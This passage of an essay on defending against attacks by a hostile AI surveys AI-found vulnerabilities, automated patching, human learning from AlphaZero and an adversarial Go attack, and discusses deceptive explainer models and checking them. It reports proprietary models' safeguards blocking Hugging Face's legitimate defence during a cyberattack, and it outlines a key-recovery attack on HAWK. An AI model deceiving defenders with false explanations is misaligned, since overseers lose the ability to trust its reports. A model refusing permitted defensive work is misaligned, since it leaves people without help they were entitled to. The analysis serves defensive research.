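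Yudkowsky worries that people often don't build defences in time even when they could. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions they had developed while using chatbots. He added that even the Covid pandemic had not led governments to stop laboratories from making viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences against the next pandemic. The newer encryption is a counterexample, since work on it began before anyone could carry out the attack it protects against. But mathematicians had described that attack exactly in the 1990s. Nobody can describe an alien attack in advance, so it may be harder to persuade anyone to pay for an explainer before the first such attack happens.

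### How far behind defenders are now

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between models that anyone can download and the best ones that companies offer to the public. For each downloadable model, he found the date when a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, defenders who rely on downloadable models are between the three-month gap that Kokotajlo considers hopeful and the six-month gap he considers fatal.

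The size of the gap depends on the test and the hardware. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) reports that the leading model scored about 63 on one index, compared with 52.6 for the best downloadable model that fits on a single server and 40 for the best that fits on a single graphics chip. An analyser running on a person's own device, as Buterin wants, would therefore be much further behind than the four months in that headline.

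These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The same lag in months may also represent more progress in future. If AI made research five times faster, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

Access can favour defenders too. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The public got a model of the same class in June. Anthropic still reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has verified, although TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. Such head starts help against human attackers who lack access. They don't help if the leading model is hostile,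 because defenders would then be getting early access to the hostile model.

Safeguards can also keep defenders from using the best AI explainers during an attack. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked proprietary models for help during a cyberattack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The company instead defended itself with GLM, a downloadable Chinese model, as the Japanese technology site @IT reported in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026).

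### What each argument turns on

- The argument about uncheckable advice turns on whether people can confirm that a countermeasure is harmless, as well as effective, when they have only just learned the facts behind it.
- The weak-or-unsafe dilemma turns on whether an AI can work out a stronger attacker's methods in hindsight while remaining too weak to overpower the people who use it.
- The argument from common origin turns on whether at least one comparably capable system is not hostile, and whether people can tell which one it is.
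- The argument from lag turns on how much permanent damage an attacker can do before the defenders have understood the attack and put a remedy in place.

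## The case for defending without waiting for human understanding

The dispute over AI explainers is about whether people could understand an alien attack with help. A third view is that they may not need to, as long as the defence works. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors could see that the people he vaccinated did not catch the disease, and that was reason enough to carry on. On this view, human understanding is still welcome, but defenders who wait for it give a fast attacker more time while people learn.

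### Blocking the route, whatever the attack

In the AI 2027 scenario, a hostile AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. In his reply, Vitalik Buterin makes a detailed case for defences that don't depend on which germ the AI chooses. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light clean the air. With constant passive testing, people learn within hours that they are infected. Treatments strengthen the immune system generally, rather than against one virus.

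He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, early detection by a factor of 3 and immune support by a factor of 1.5. If the effects are independent, together they cut it by a factor of 18. A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. Epidemiologists usually put it between 12 and 18 for measles in a population with no immunity. Dividing 15, the middle of that range, by 18 gives about 0.8. When the reproduction number is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, so a thousand initial cases would lead to about 5,000 more before the outbreak died out. Without the measures, they would lead to 15,000 more in the first round alone.

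The margin is thin. Buterin estimates that the measures together would cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20, and at 10 the reproduction number would be 1.5, so the disease would keep spreading. If cleaner air reached only half the places where people infect each other, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the reproduction number would be about 2.1. Buterin replies that much larger reductions are possible in theory, and that the defence doesn't have to be perfect, because a good chance that its attack would fail even partly might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position.

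A filter works without anyone knowing what it has caught, but PCR, the standard laboratory test, copies genetic sequences that people already know, so it can't find a new virus. Buterin therefore also wants sensors that read the genetic material in the environment and flag unfamiliar viral sequences.

Even a filter blocks only one route, so it does nothing about poison in food. Buterin concedes that his biological measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). To choose a broad measure, defenders need to know how an attack will arrive, but not how it does its damage. That helps a lot against alien attacks, because people know far more about the ways into a body or a building than about what could cause harm once inside. But an attacker who can see which routes defenders have blocked will look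 for another.

### Repair by machine

Broad measures can limit the damage from an attack without removing the flaw it used. In software, AI systems can now remove many flaws themselves. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final, in which systems from seven teams ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most modelled on past ones, in real open-source programs, one of which was 4.9 million lines long.

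The systems could submit four kinds of work:

| Submission | What it had to contain | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Alert assessment | A judgement on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A grouping of submissions that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

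The points reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A wrong bundle could lose points because a false link between a flaw and a patch wastes the most time. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. The penalty for inaccuracy was negligible for systems that were 90% accurate, but cut the score by 13% at 40% accuracy. None of the four submissions had to explain to a person why the code was wrong.

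DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, with 12. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

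These results depended on people judging whether the repairs worked. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, notes that the organisers reviewed the patches by hand after the competition, so a patch had to do more than stop the crash and pass the tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the same 63 flaws. Experts examined the patches that had passed every automatic check and found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. The two highest-scoring teams in the final did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches also failed.

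The experts spent about a week of work on each agent's patches, whereas the agents' use of language models cost $120 and $222. The models date from 2025, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. But defenders who judge a repair only by whether it works need tests good enough to replace an expert, and in this experiment more than a third of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

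### Proof instead of testing

Mathematical proof can cover cases that no test would reach. A program that reads 16-byte messages could receive 2¹²⁸ different ones, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. Programmers can instead write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must never do, and prove that the program meets it for every message. If the specification forbids writing to memory outside a certain area, the proof rules out every attack that depends on doing so, including attacks that nobody would understand.

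Buterin expects AI to make this practical on a large scale. If only an attacker had a superhuman bug-finder, they would find many flaws at first. But once such tools are openly available, developers can use them to find bugs and prove code correct before releasing it, and he thinks defenders then gain the advantage. He admits this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts. He expects bugs to remain where people's intentions are too complicated to state exactly, and in software where security isn't critical. He argues that neither exception applies to preventing attackers from taking control of systems that keep people alive. He also wants similar verification for hardware.

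A proof covers only what the specification mentions. If a program has a flawless proof that it sends only the right answers, but the specification leaves out how long it may take to send them, the timing attack in the earlier example would still leak its encryption key. People think to include timing only if they know it can reveal secrets, so the facts behind an alien attack are the ones most likely to be missing from the specification.

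### Acting on advice without the reasons

Defenders who act before they understand an attack will often have to follow an AI's advice without knowing the reasons for it. People have followed the advice of human experts in the same way. Two such cases from cryptography, both involving the US National Security Agency (NSA), turned out very differently from each other.

An IBM team designed a cipher called DES around 1974, and it became a US national standard in 1977. It relies on eight tables, known as S-boxes, that each turn six bits into four. The government published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them, and many people suspected a hidden weakness. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had built them to resist an attack that outside researchers did not publish until around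 1990.

In that attack, now known as differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes in its key by flipping the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same whatever the key is. The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key, until it reaches an S-box, which may change it in several ways. If one change is much more likely than the others, the attacker can keep following the difference with a good chance of being right, and eventually work out the key.

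IBM chose the S-box tables so that no input difference would produce the same output difference in more than 8 of the 32 pairs. An attacker therefore has at most a one-in-four chance of predicting the change at each S-box, and about one in a million across ten. Other design rules forced the difference through many S-boxes. As a result, the attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which makes it impractical. Coppersmith explains that IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

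The NSA's influence was not all good. According to a declassified history of the agency, it also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Critics said 56 bits was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours by trying keys one after another. The critics were right about the key length because anyone could count the possible keys, but many of them were wrong about the S-boxes, which they had no such way to judge.

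The other case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. The NSA supplied it, and the US standards agency NIST included it in a 2006 standard. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, an account from inside NIST, Kelsey (2015) explains that whoever chooses the points can give themselves a back door, which would let them use a short stretch of the output to predict what comes next. The standard included a procedure for choosing the points in a way that proves there is no back door, but apparently nobody ever used it.

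Cryptographers warned about the method while the standard was still a draft, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Soon after the standard was published, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly pointed out the possible back door (*The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, 2013). NIST kept recommending the method until September 2013, when news reports based on Edward Snowden's leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the back door. NIST then removed the method from the standard (NIST, 2014). Kelsey concedes that NIST had relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and that the editing committee had ignored or played down outside criticism.

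In both cases, outsiders saw unexplained numbers and a secretive agency with more expertise than they had. The numbers in DES protected its users, while those in Dual_EC_DRBG very probably exposed its users. Following unexplained advice means relying on the adviser, and the key length in DES shows that the same adviser can help on one point and do harm on another. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it and reject it when necessary.

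That condition is hard to meet if the adviser is an AI that knows facts people don't. The unused procedure in Dual_EC_DRBG suggests that defenders who can't follow an adviser's reasons may still be able to partly protect themselves by limiting its choices, for example by generating any arbitrary-looking numbers on their own.

### Too few people to check everything

Requiring human understanding is already delaying work on ordinary flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes security company VulnCheck's critical review of Project Glasswing, the programme behind Anthropic's early release of Mythos. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in early November, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after open-source programs. About 30,000 other findings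 were not yet in the ledger. Anthropic had said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number of fixes had risen by only 15 in eight weeks. At that rate, clearing the 4,866 reported flaws would take almost 50 years. The true rate is certainly higher, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. The German site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that the ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

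Organisations with enough staff can fix flaws much faster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. It also reports that some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to write fixes.

Automatic repair could reduce these maintainers' workload, but human checking also catches mistakes. Daniel Stenberg maintains cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of 34 reports about it from Anthropic, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. A system that acted on every report could have changed working code 19 times for no benefit.

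### The cost of haste

Defenders have good reason to hurry. In November 2026, Google reported that hackers were using AI to study published patches and exploit the flaws those patches fix. But patching quickly also has risks. On 17 November, an internal NSA network for classified communications went down. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the patching of a flaw that AI had helped find the month before in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. He said some systems had not come back up as expected, in an interview quoted by the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

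The NSA itself mentioned only routine maintenance and said its most critical functions had kept working, according to Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a form of maintenance.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration had outages within the same week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A fix can therefore seem to work for months before it causes trouble. Organisations can reduce the risk by installing a fix on a few machines first, but this leaves the other machines exposed for longer.

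### What people lose by not understanding

Defenders who don't understand an attack may fix one case and miss others like it. Some of the bad patches that Zhang and colleagues examined had this problem. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, the agents often capped the number of repetitions, leaving the cause in place. In a networking library called Mongoose, they repaired the files named in the crash reports but missed a combined copy of the same code. Both mistakes resemble the incomplete human patches in Stone's review.

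However, AI systems can sometimes fix a whole class of flaws without human help. In the final, one function in a program called Shadowsocks had the same flaw in five places. Three systems patched instances they had never managed to trigger, and some of them recognised the pattern and fixed all five together. This suggests that generalising from one flaw to others like it doesn't always require a person. But people who haven't learned the lesson themselves can't apply it where nobody has sent an AI to look.

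People who don't understand an attack also can't tell when a defence against it has stopped working. DES would have encrypted and decrypted messages correctly with almost any numbers in its S-boxes. If an engineer in 1980 had replaced IBM's numbers with random ones, the cipher would have passed every ordinary test but become much easier to break. Only people who knew about the secret attack would have seen the problem. Maintenance staff can measure whether an air filter is blocked, but years without an outbreak could mean either that the filters are working or that nobody has attacked. Somebody who doesn't know which may switch them off to save money.

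These objections matter less for a temporary defence. Defenders can install a fix because it passes its tests, then study it while it holds. That works as long as people learn faster than new attacks arrive. Otherwise defenders will depend on more and more defences that only their AI systems can maintain.

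## Whether people can learn methods they could not have invented

Defenders can study an attack while a temporary fix holds, but this helps only if people can learn the attacker's methods. The best evidence on whether they can comes from chess and Go. Programs have beaten the strongest human players at both games for years, perhaps because they contain knowledge that people lack and not only because they calculate faster. Researchers can also test whether a lesson worked by giving players new positions to solve.

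### Teaching chess grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero for ideas that people lacked, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the players as top grandmasters and former and current world champions.

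AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search that tries out sequences of moves. From any starting position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several that it rejects. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, that could stand for the idea behind AlphaZero's preference. Multiplying *v* by a position's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives that position a score. They chose the *v* that solves

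minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ is the network's list for the position *t* moves into the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its list for the same point in a rejected one. The preferred line must therefore score at least as high all the way along. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the entries in *v*, pushes most of them to zero and so removes whatever has nothing to do with the idea. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The method assumes that the network stores ideas in this simple additive form, so it would miss any that it stores in another way.

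The researchers then filtered the ideas in two ways. To find ideas that were new to people, they compared positions from AlphaZero's games with those from grandmasters' games. In two late layers of the network, AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than the human games did, and the researchers kept only ideas that used this extra variety. To find ideas that could be learned, they showed example positions to a second AI that lacked the idea and checked whether it then improved faster at similar positions. Examples chosen with a random *v* did not speed up its improvement.

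The surviving ideas had no names, and Schut and colleagues warn that naming them could oversimplify them. In one example, White's strongest pieces are lined up against the black king, and most players would keep attacking by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

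Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that used the same ideas, and finally solved a new set. Schut and colleagues counted how often the players found AlphaZero's choice:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per set for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the group went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The lesson also failed to convey at least one of the ideas.

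All four players improved, but the puzzles after the lesson were different from those before it and may have been easier. A control group that solved both sets without the lesson would have shown whether they were, but the main text doesn't describe one. The players could also have learned something much cruder than the ideas, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move in a puzzle from AlphaZero.

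Even if the lesson worked as intended, AlphaZero's ideas are a mild case. They mostly combine familiar chess concepts in ways that break with human principles, so an attack built from such ideas would be unimagined rather than alien. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although nothing in its training encouraged it to play like a person. A grandmaster therefore already knows most of what a lesson needs to build on, unlike someone from the 11th century looking at an air conditioner.

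The filters also picked out ideas that another AI could learn from examples. The experiment is therefore evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned, but it gives little evidence of how much.

### What Go players learned after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, although nobody controlled the conditions. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Players began to make significantly better decisions after AI overtook them. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves.

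A professional could improve on this measure just by memorising the openings a program plays most often. An earlier paper by Shin and two co-authors, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), helps separate copying from understanding. After AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players could study its published games, but these contained only moves. Later, free programs such as Leela Zero let players enter any position and see, for each option, the estimated chance of winning and the moves the program predicted would follow. Professionals' decisions improved mainly once they had this analysis.

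The analysis programs came later than the published games, so players had also had more time to absorb the new style. Still, the result makes sense, because a published game shows only what followed the moves that were played, while an analysis program can also show what would have followed the move a player wanted to make. An explainer that only replays an attack has the same limit as a published game. Defenders would probably learn more from one that lets them change a step and see whether the attack still works.

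### People learned an attack that programs could not stop

In Go, people have also learned to use a real attack that an AI discovered. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, even though it did not play Go well.

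In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. To use the trick, the attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring itself. KataGo doesn't react until it is too late to save the ring, although a human opponent would easily notice the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned the method from the attacking program's games. He then won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help. This is more convincing than a puzzle score because he used the method against an opponent that no person could expect to beat by normal play.

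Defending against the attack went much less well. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences for KataGo: training it on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different type. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained to beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same encirclement.

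People therefore knew how to carry out the attack, when it worked and roughly which class it belonged to, but they still could not stop attacks of that class. Nobody knew why the network misjudges a ring. The new type of network was a test of one guess about the cause, and it was vulnerable too. They also had no equivalent of the prepared statement, because nobody can simply write a rule about rings into a trained network. Its developers can only supply more examples and hope it generalises from them.

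Ordinary software should be easier to repair than a neural network, since people can edit it line by line. If an attack that people could not have invented targets a neural network, defenders may need to understand the network as well as the attack. The same difficulty arises when the target is a human mind, which nobody can edit line by line either, though defenders can at least warn people.

### Learning on the job in computer security

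Most defenders are less skilled than world champions and have to meet deadlines. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) reports the study of 48 people that later served as the human benchmark for AI models. Half were novices and half were experts. Each analysed one program with a language model's help and another without it, then wrote an account of how each program worked. The researchers marked these accounts out of eight. With help, novices earned points almost twice as fast and roughly kept pace with the experts. The experts gained very little, and some lost time to flaws that the model had invented.

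That is encouraging for teaching defenders quickly, but the novices could use the model throughout, and nobody tested what they could do without it the next day. A second finding was that people who named more of the program's parts and wrote more notes themselves tended to understand it better, while names and notes supplied by the model had no such link. Perhaps better analysts simply take more notes. But if doing this work helps people understand a program, they lose that benefit when an AI gives them a finished write-up.

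Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this more directly. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java code themselves, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three pieces and asked the participants to find them. Until then, the participants did not know the study was about understanding.

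| | Wrote it themselves | Produced it with a chatbot | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time per error found | 37 seconds | 60 seconds | 109 seconds |

Using the chatbot reduced the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15. Participants still understood the resulting code much better than code they had never seen, so the loss of understanding was fairly small. It was larger for those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged less with the task. The chatbot ran on a small local model that often needed correcting, so participants probably had to think more than they would with a current system. The tasks were also only one method long, and several participants expected the loss of understanding to grow with larger programs.

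People don't always notice what they have failed to learn. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding, 18 gave the same rating to the code they wrote and the code they generated. Oertel and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people who handed part of a task to a tool did worse on a surprise memory test. Knowing about the test beforehand removed almost all of the harm. Defenders may therefore learn more from the same lesson if they expect to explain the attack to colleagues without the explainer's help.

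### When people accept the wrong explanation

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked people who were not security analysts to judge suspicious emails (34 participants) or network traffic (24 participants), with and without an AI assistant. The assistant helped more with network traffic, which was less familiar to them. They caught about 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with the assistant. A lesson can also teach people something false.

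In 42 cases, a participant started with the wrong answer and the assistant gave the right one. The participant switched in 28 of these cases. In eight other cases, a participant who had been right switched to the assistant's wrong answer. For emails, the odds that a participant would follow the assistant's verdict were almost five times as high when the verdict was definite (the regression coefficient was 1.57, and *e*^1.57 is about 4.8), whether or not it was correct.

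People in the same experiment may have kept some of what they learned. Participants who started with the assistant later did better when they judged emails alone. But those who started alone also improved, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Each person judged only six emails, and the assistant for that task was Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

The form of an explanation may affect how critically people read it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged a series of security alerts with AI recommendations. They judged 65% of alerts correctly when they saw only how confident the AI was, and 71% when they saw two or three sentences of reasons. They reached 78% with counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the AI's verdict, such as the sender's address being absent from a list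 of known threats. A confidence bar with reasons available on request did best, at 82%, though its lead over counterfactuals could easily be due to chance.

Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Counterfactuals took longer and felt harder, but they let people test the explanation instead of just reading it, much as the Go programs let players try their own moves. Rajhans works for a security company, and each participant saw only four alerts in each style, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Adding explanations also doesn't always help. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) cites a case where analysts seldom used an explanatory tool their workplace had installed, and became no more accurate.

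Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Most valued language models for reports and other routine work but rejected them for central decisions such as analysing an incident. False alarms have long been the main burden of the job, but as these teams hand more work to AI, their concern is shifting to real attacks they might miss because they trusted the model.

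Some of the same people already use AI to teach. One security chief had installed an assistant that trains new staff, writes its own exercises and certifies their skills, and he said that training had become much faster. An engineer at another organisation was glad that junior analysts now ask an AI tool their questions, because this freed senior staff for more important work. But senior staff also hear fewer of the questions that reveal what a junior colleague has misunderstood.

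### A tutor that keeps track of its pupil

A good teacher would address several of these problems by finding out what the pupil knows and leaving some of the work to the pupil. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should teach people this way. Been Kim also worked on the AlphaZero experiment, where the four grandmasters had to learn from example positions and could not ask questions.

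Under the proposal, the model uses a long conversation to infer what its user knows and misunderstands. It chooses the next step accordingly and offers help without waiting for the right question. Kim and colleagues borrow a principle from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard to manage alone but possible with guidance. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, and sets puzzles that lead up to a new idea. It also gives the idea a made-up name so that the player can discuss it with the model, since human chess has no word for it.

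Teaching through conversation would suit alien attacks well, since an explanation has to supply missing facts in an order the listener can follow. The explainer could also use a defender's wrong answers to identify which fact they still lack. However, Kim and colleagues' chess tutor is hypothetical, and they expect such teaching to be hard to evaluate. The pupil's replies shape the lesson, so two people may receive quite different lessons from the same model. They suggest ending with a written summary that other people can examine.

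Kim and colleagues also warn that the approach depends on a cooperative model. Because a conversation may leave out important things, they consider direct inspection of a model's internal workings a better fit for high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. An explainer used against a dangerous attacker is such a case. Tutoring would make the problem worse, because a model that can identify exactly what a defender doesn't understand can also predict which false explanations that defender would accept. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false story consistent.

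### Methods with no explanation short enough to learn

The Go attack can be described in a paragraph, and a few example positions were apparently enough to convey some of AlphaZero's ideas. Other attacks might be impossible for even a perfect tutor to explain, because they rely on a method that has no description short enough for a person to hold in mind.

Chess endgames suggest that for people to learn a method, its description has to be short and also something they can reason with. Computers have found perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In one such position, a player can force checkmate, but only after 549 moves against the best defence. Strong players can check that each move is legal, but for most of the sequence they can't say what the moves are for. Perfect play does have a short description, because the procedure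 that builds the database takes little code. But "try everything, working backwards" doesn't help a person choose the next move.

Mathematicians measure the first of these properties by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. A simple count proves that most long strings of bits have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be shortened by more than *k* bits. For *k* = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

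Most attacks may still be explainable. Almost all of those strings are random noise, but an attack has to work in a world full of regularities, and an attack that exploits a regularity can usually be described in terms of it. The most likely exceptions are attacks on one particular brain or neural network. Such an attack might depend on thousands of accidental details of how its target learned, with no common principle behind them. Defenders could then record exactly what happened but learn nothing general from it.

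Failing to find an explanation would not be enough to establish that people cannot learn a method. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent proof system has a limit beyond which it can't prove that a particular string has no shorter description. The evidence would have to come from experiments on learning.

One such experiment would give people explanations of increasing length, say one page, ten pages and a hundred, and then test them on variants of the attack that none of the explanations mention. If the method rests on a principle people can grasp, their scores on these variants should jump once the explanation includes it. If it doesn't, longer explanations would help only with the cases they list, and people would still be guessing on the new variants. An AI that studied the same cases should take the test too. If it did well on the new variants and people did not, there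 would be a pattern to learn, and the problem would be either the human learners or the explanations they were given. Researchers would need to try several different explainers before concluding that the problem was the learners.

The AlphaZero experiment had part of this design, since another AI could learn every idea it taught. The idea that people failed to learn may therefore be beyond them, but the evidence is weak because they were taught with only a few examples and no spoken explanation. A better teacher could overturn even a much stronger result, since a simple explanation can take a long time to find. Astronomers compiled tables of the planets' positions for many centuries before Newton found a law of gravitation that fits on one line.

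## Whether people can check an explanation of an attack

A false explanation can be as easy to learn as a true one, so defenders also need ways to check what an explainer teaches them. Claude Mythos Preview found two attacks on cryptography, both published on 28 July 2026, that differ greatly in how hard they are to check. Anyone with a large server can confirm the first in a few hours by running a program, but the second would take too long to run for anyone ever to see it work.

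### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and in May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for new standards.

HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are endless regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. The same lattice has many descriptions. Neat ones use short directions at right angles, while messy ones use long, slanting directions that reach the same points. HAWK's secret key is a neat description of a lattice, and its public key is in effect a messy one. It is easy to turn a neat description into a messy one, but nobody knows a fast way to do the reverse.

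A symmetry of a lattice is a way of moving it so that every point lands where a point was before. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, van Gent and Pulles proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice could recover the key by solving a puzzle of at most half the size. Similarly, a shredded picture is easier to reassemble if you know that its left half mirrors its right. But van Gent and Pulles didn't know of any such symmetry that an attacker could find.

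Mythos found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, explain that HAWK's numbers are sums of powers of a single number, ζ (zeta). If you flip the sign of every odd power, all the additions and multiplications still work. Earlier attacks on this kind of puzzle had used a different flip. Applying this one to the secret key gives a second key, and a certain matrix turns the first key into the second. The attacker doesn't know either key but can still find the matrix:

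1. The attacker writes down equations that the matrix must satisfy, using only numbers from the public key. For HAWK-256, the smallest version of the scheme, the solutions form a new lattice with 256 dimensions, where the original has 512.
2. The attacker computes the shortest vectors in the new lattice. There are 258 of them, all equally short, and the matrix is one of them. This is the slow step.
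3. A simple test for odd and even entries leaves only two candidates, the matrix and its negative. Either one leads to a neat description of the original grid, which signs messages as well as the owner's key does.

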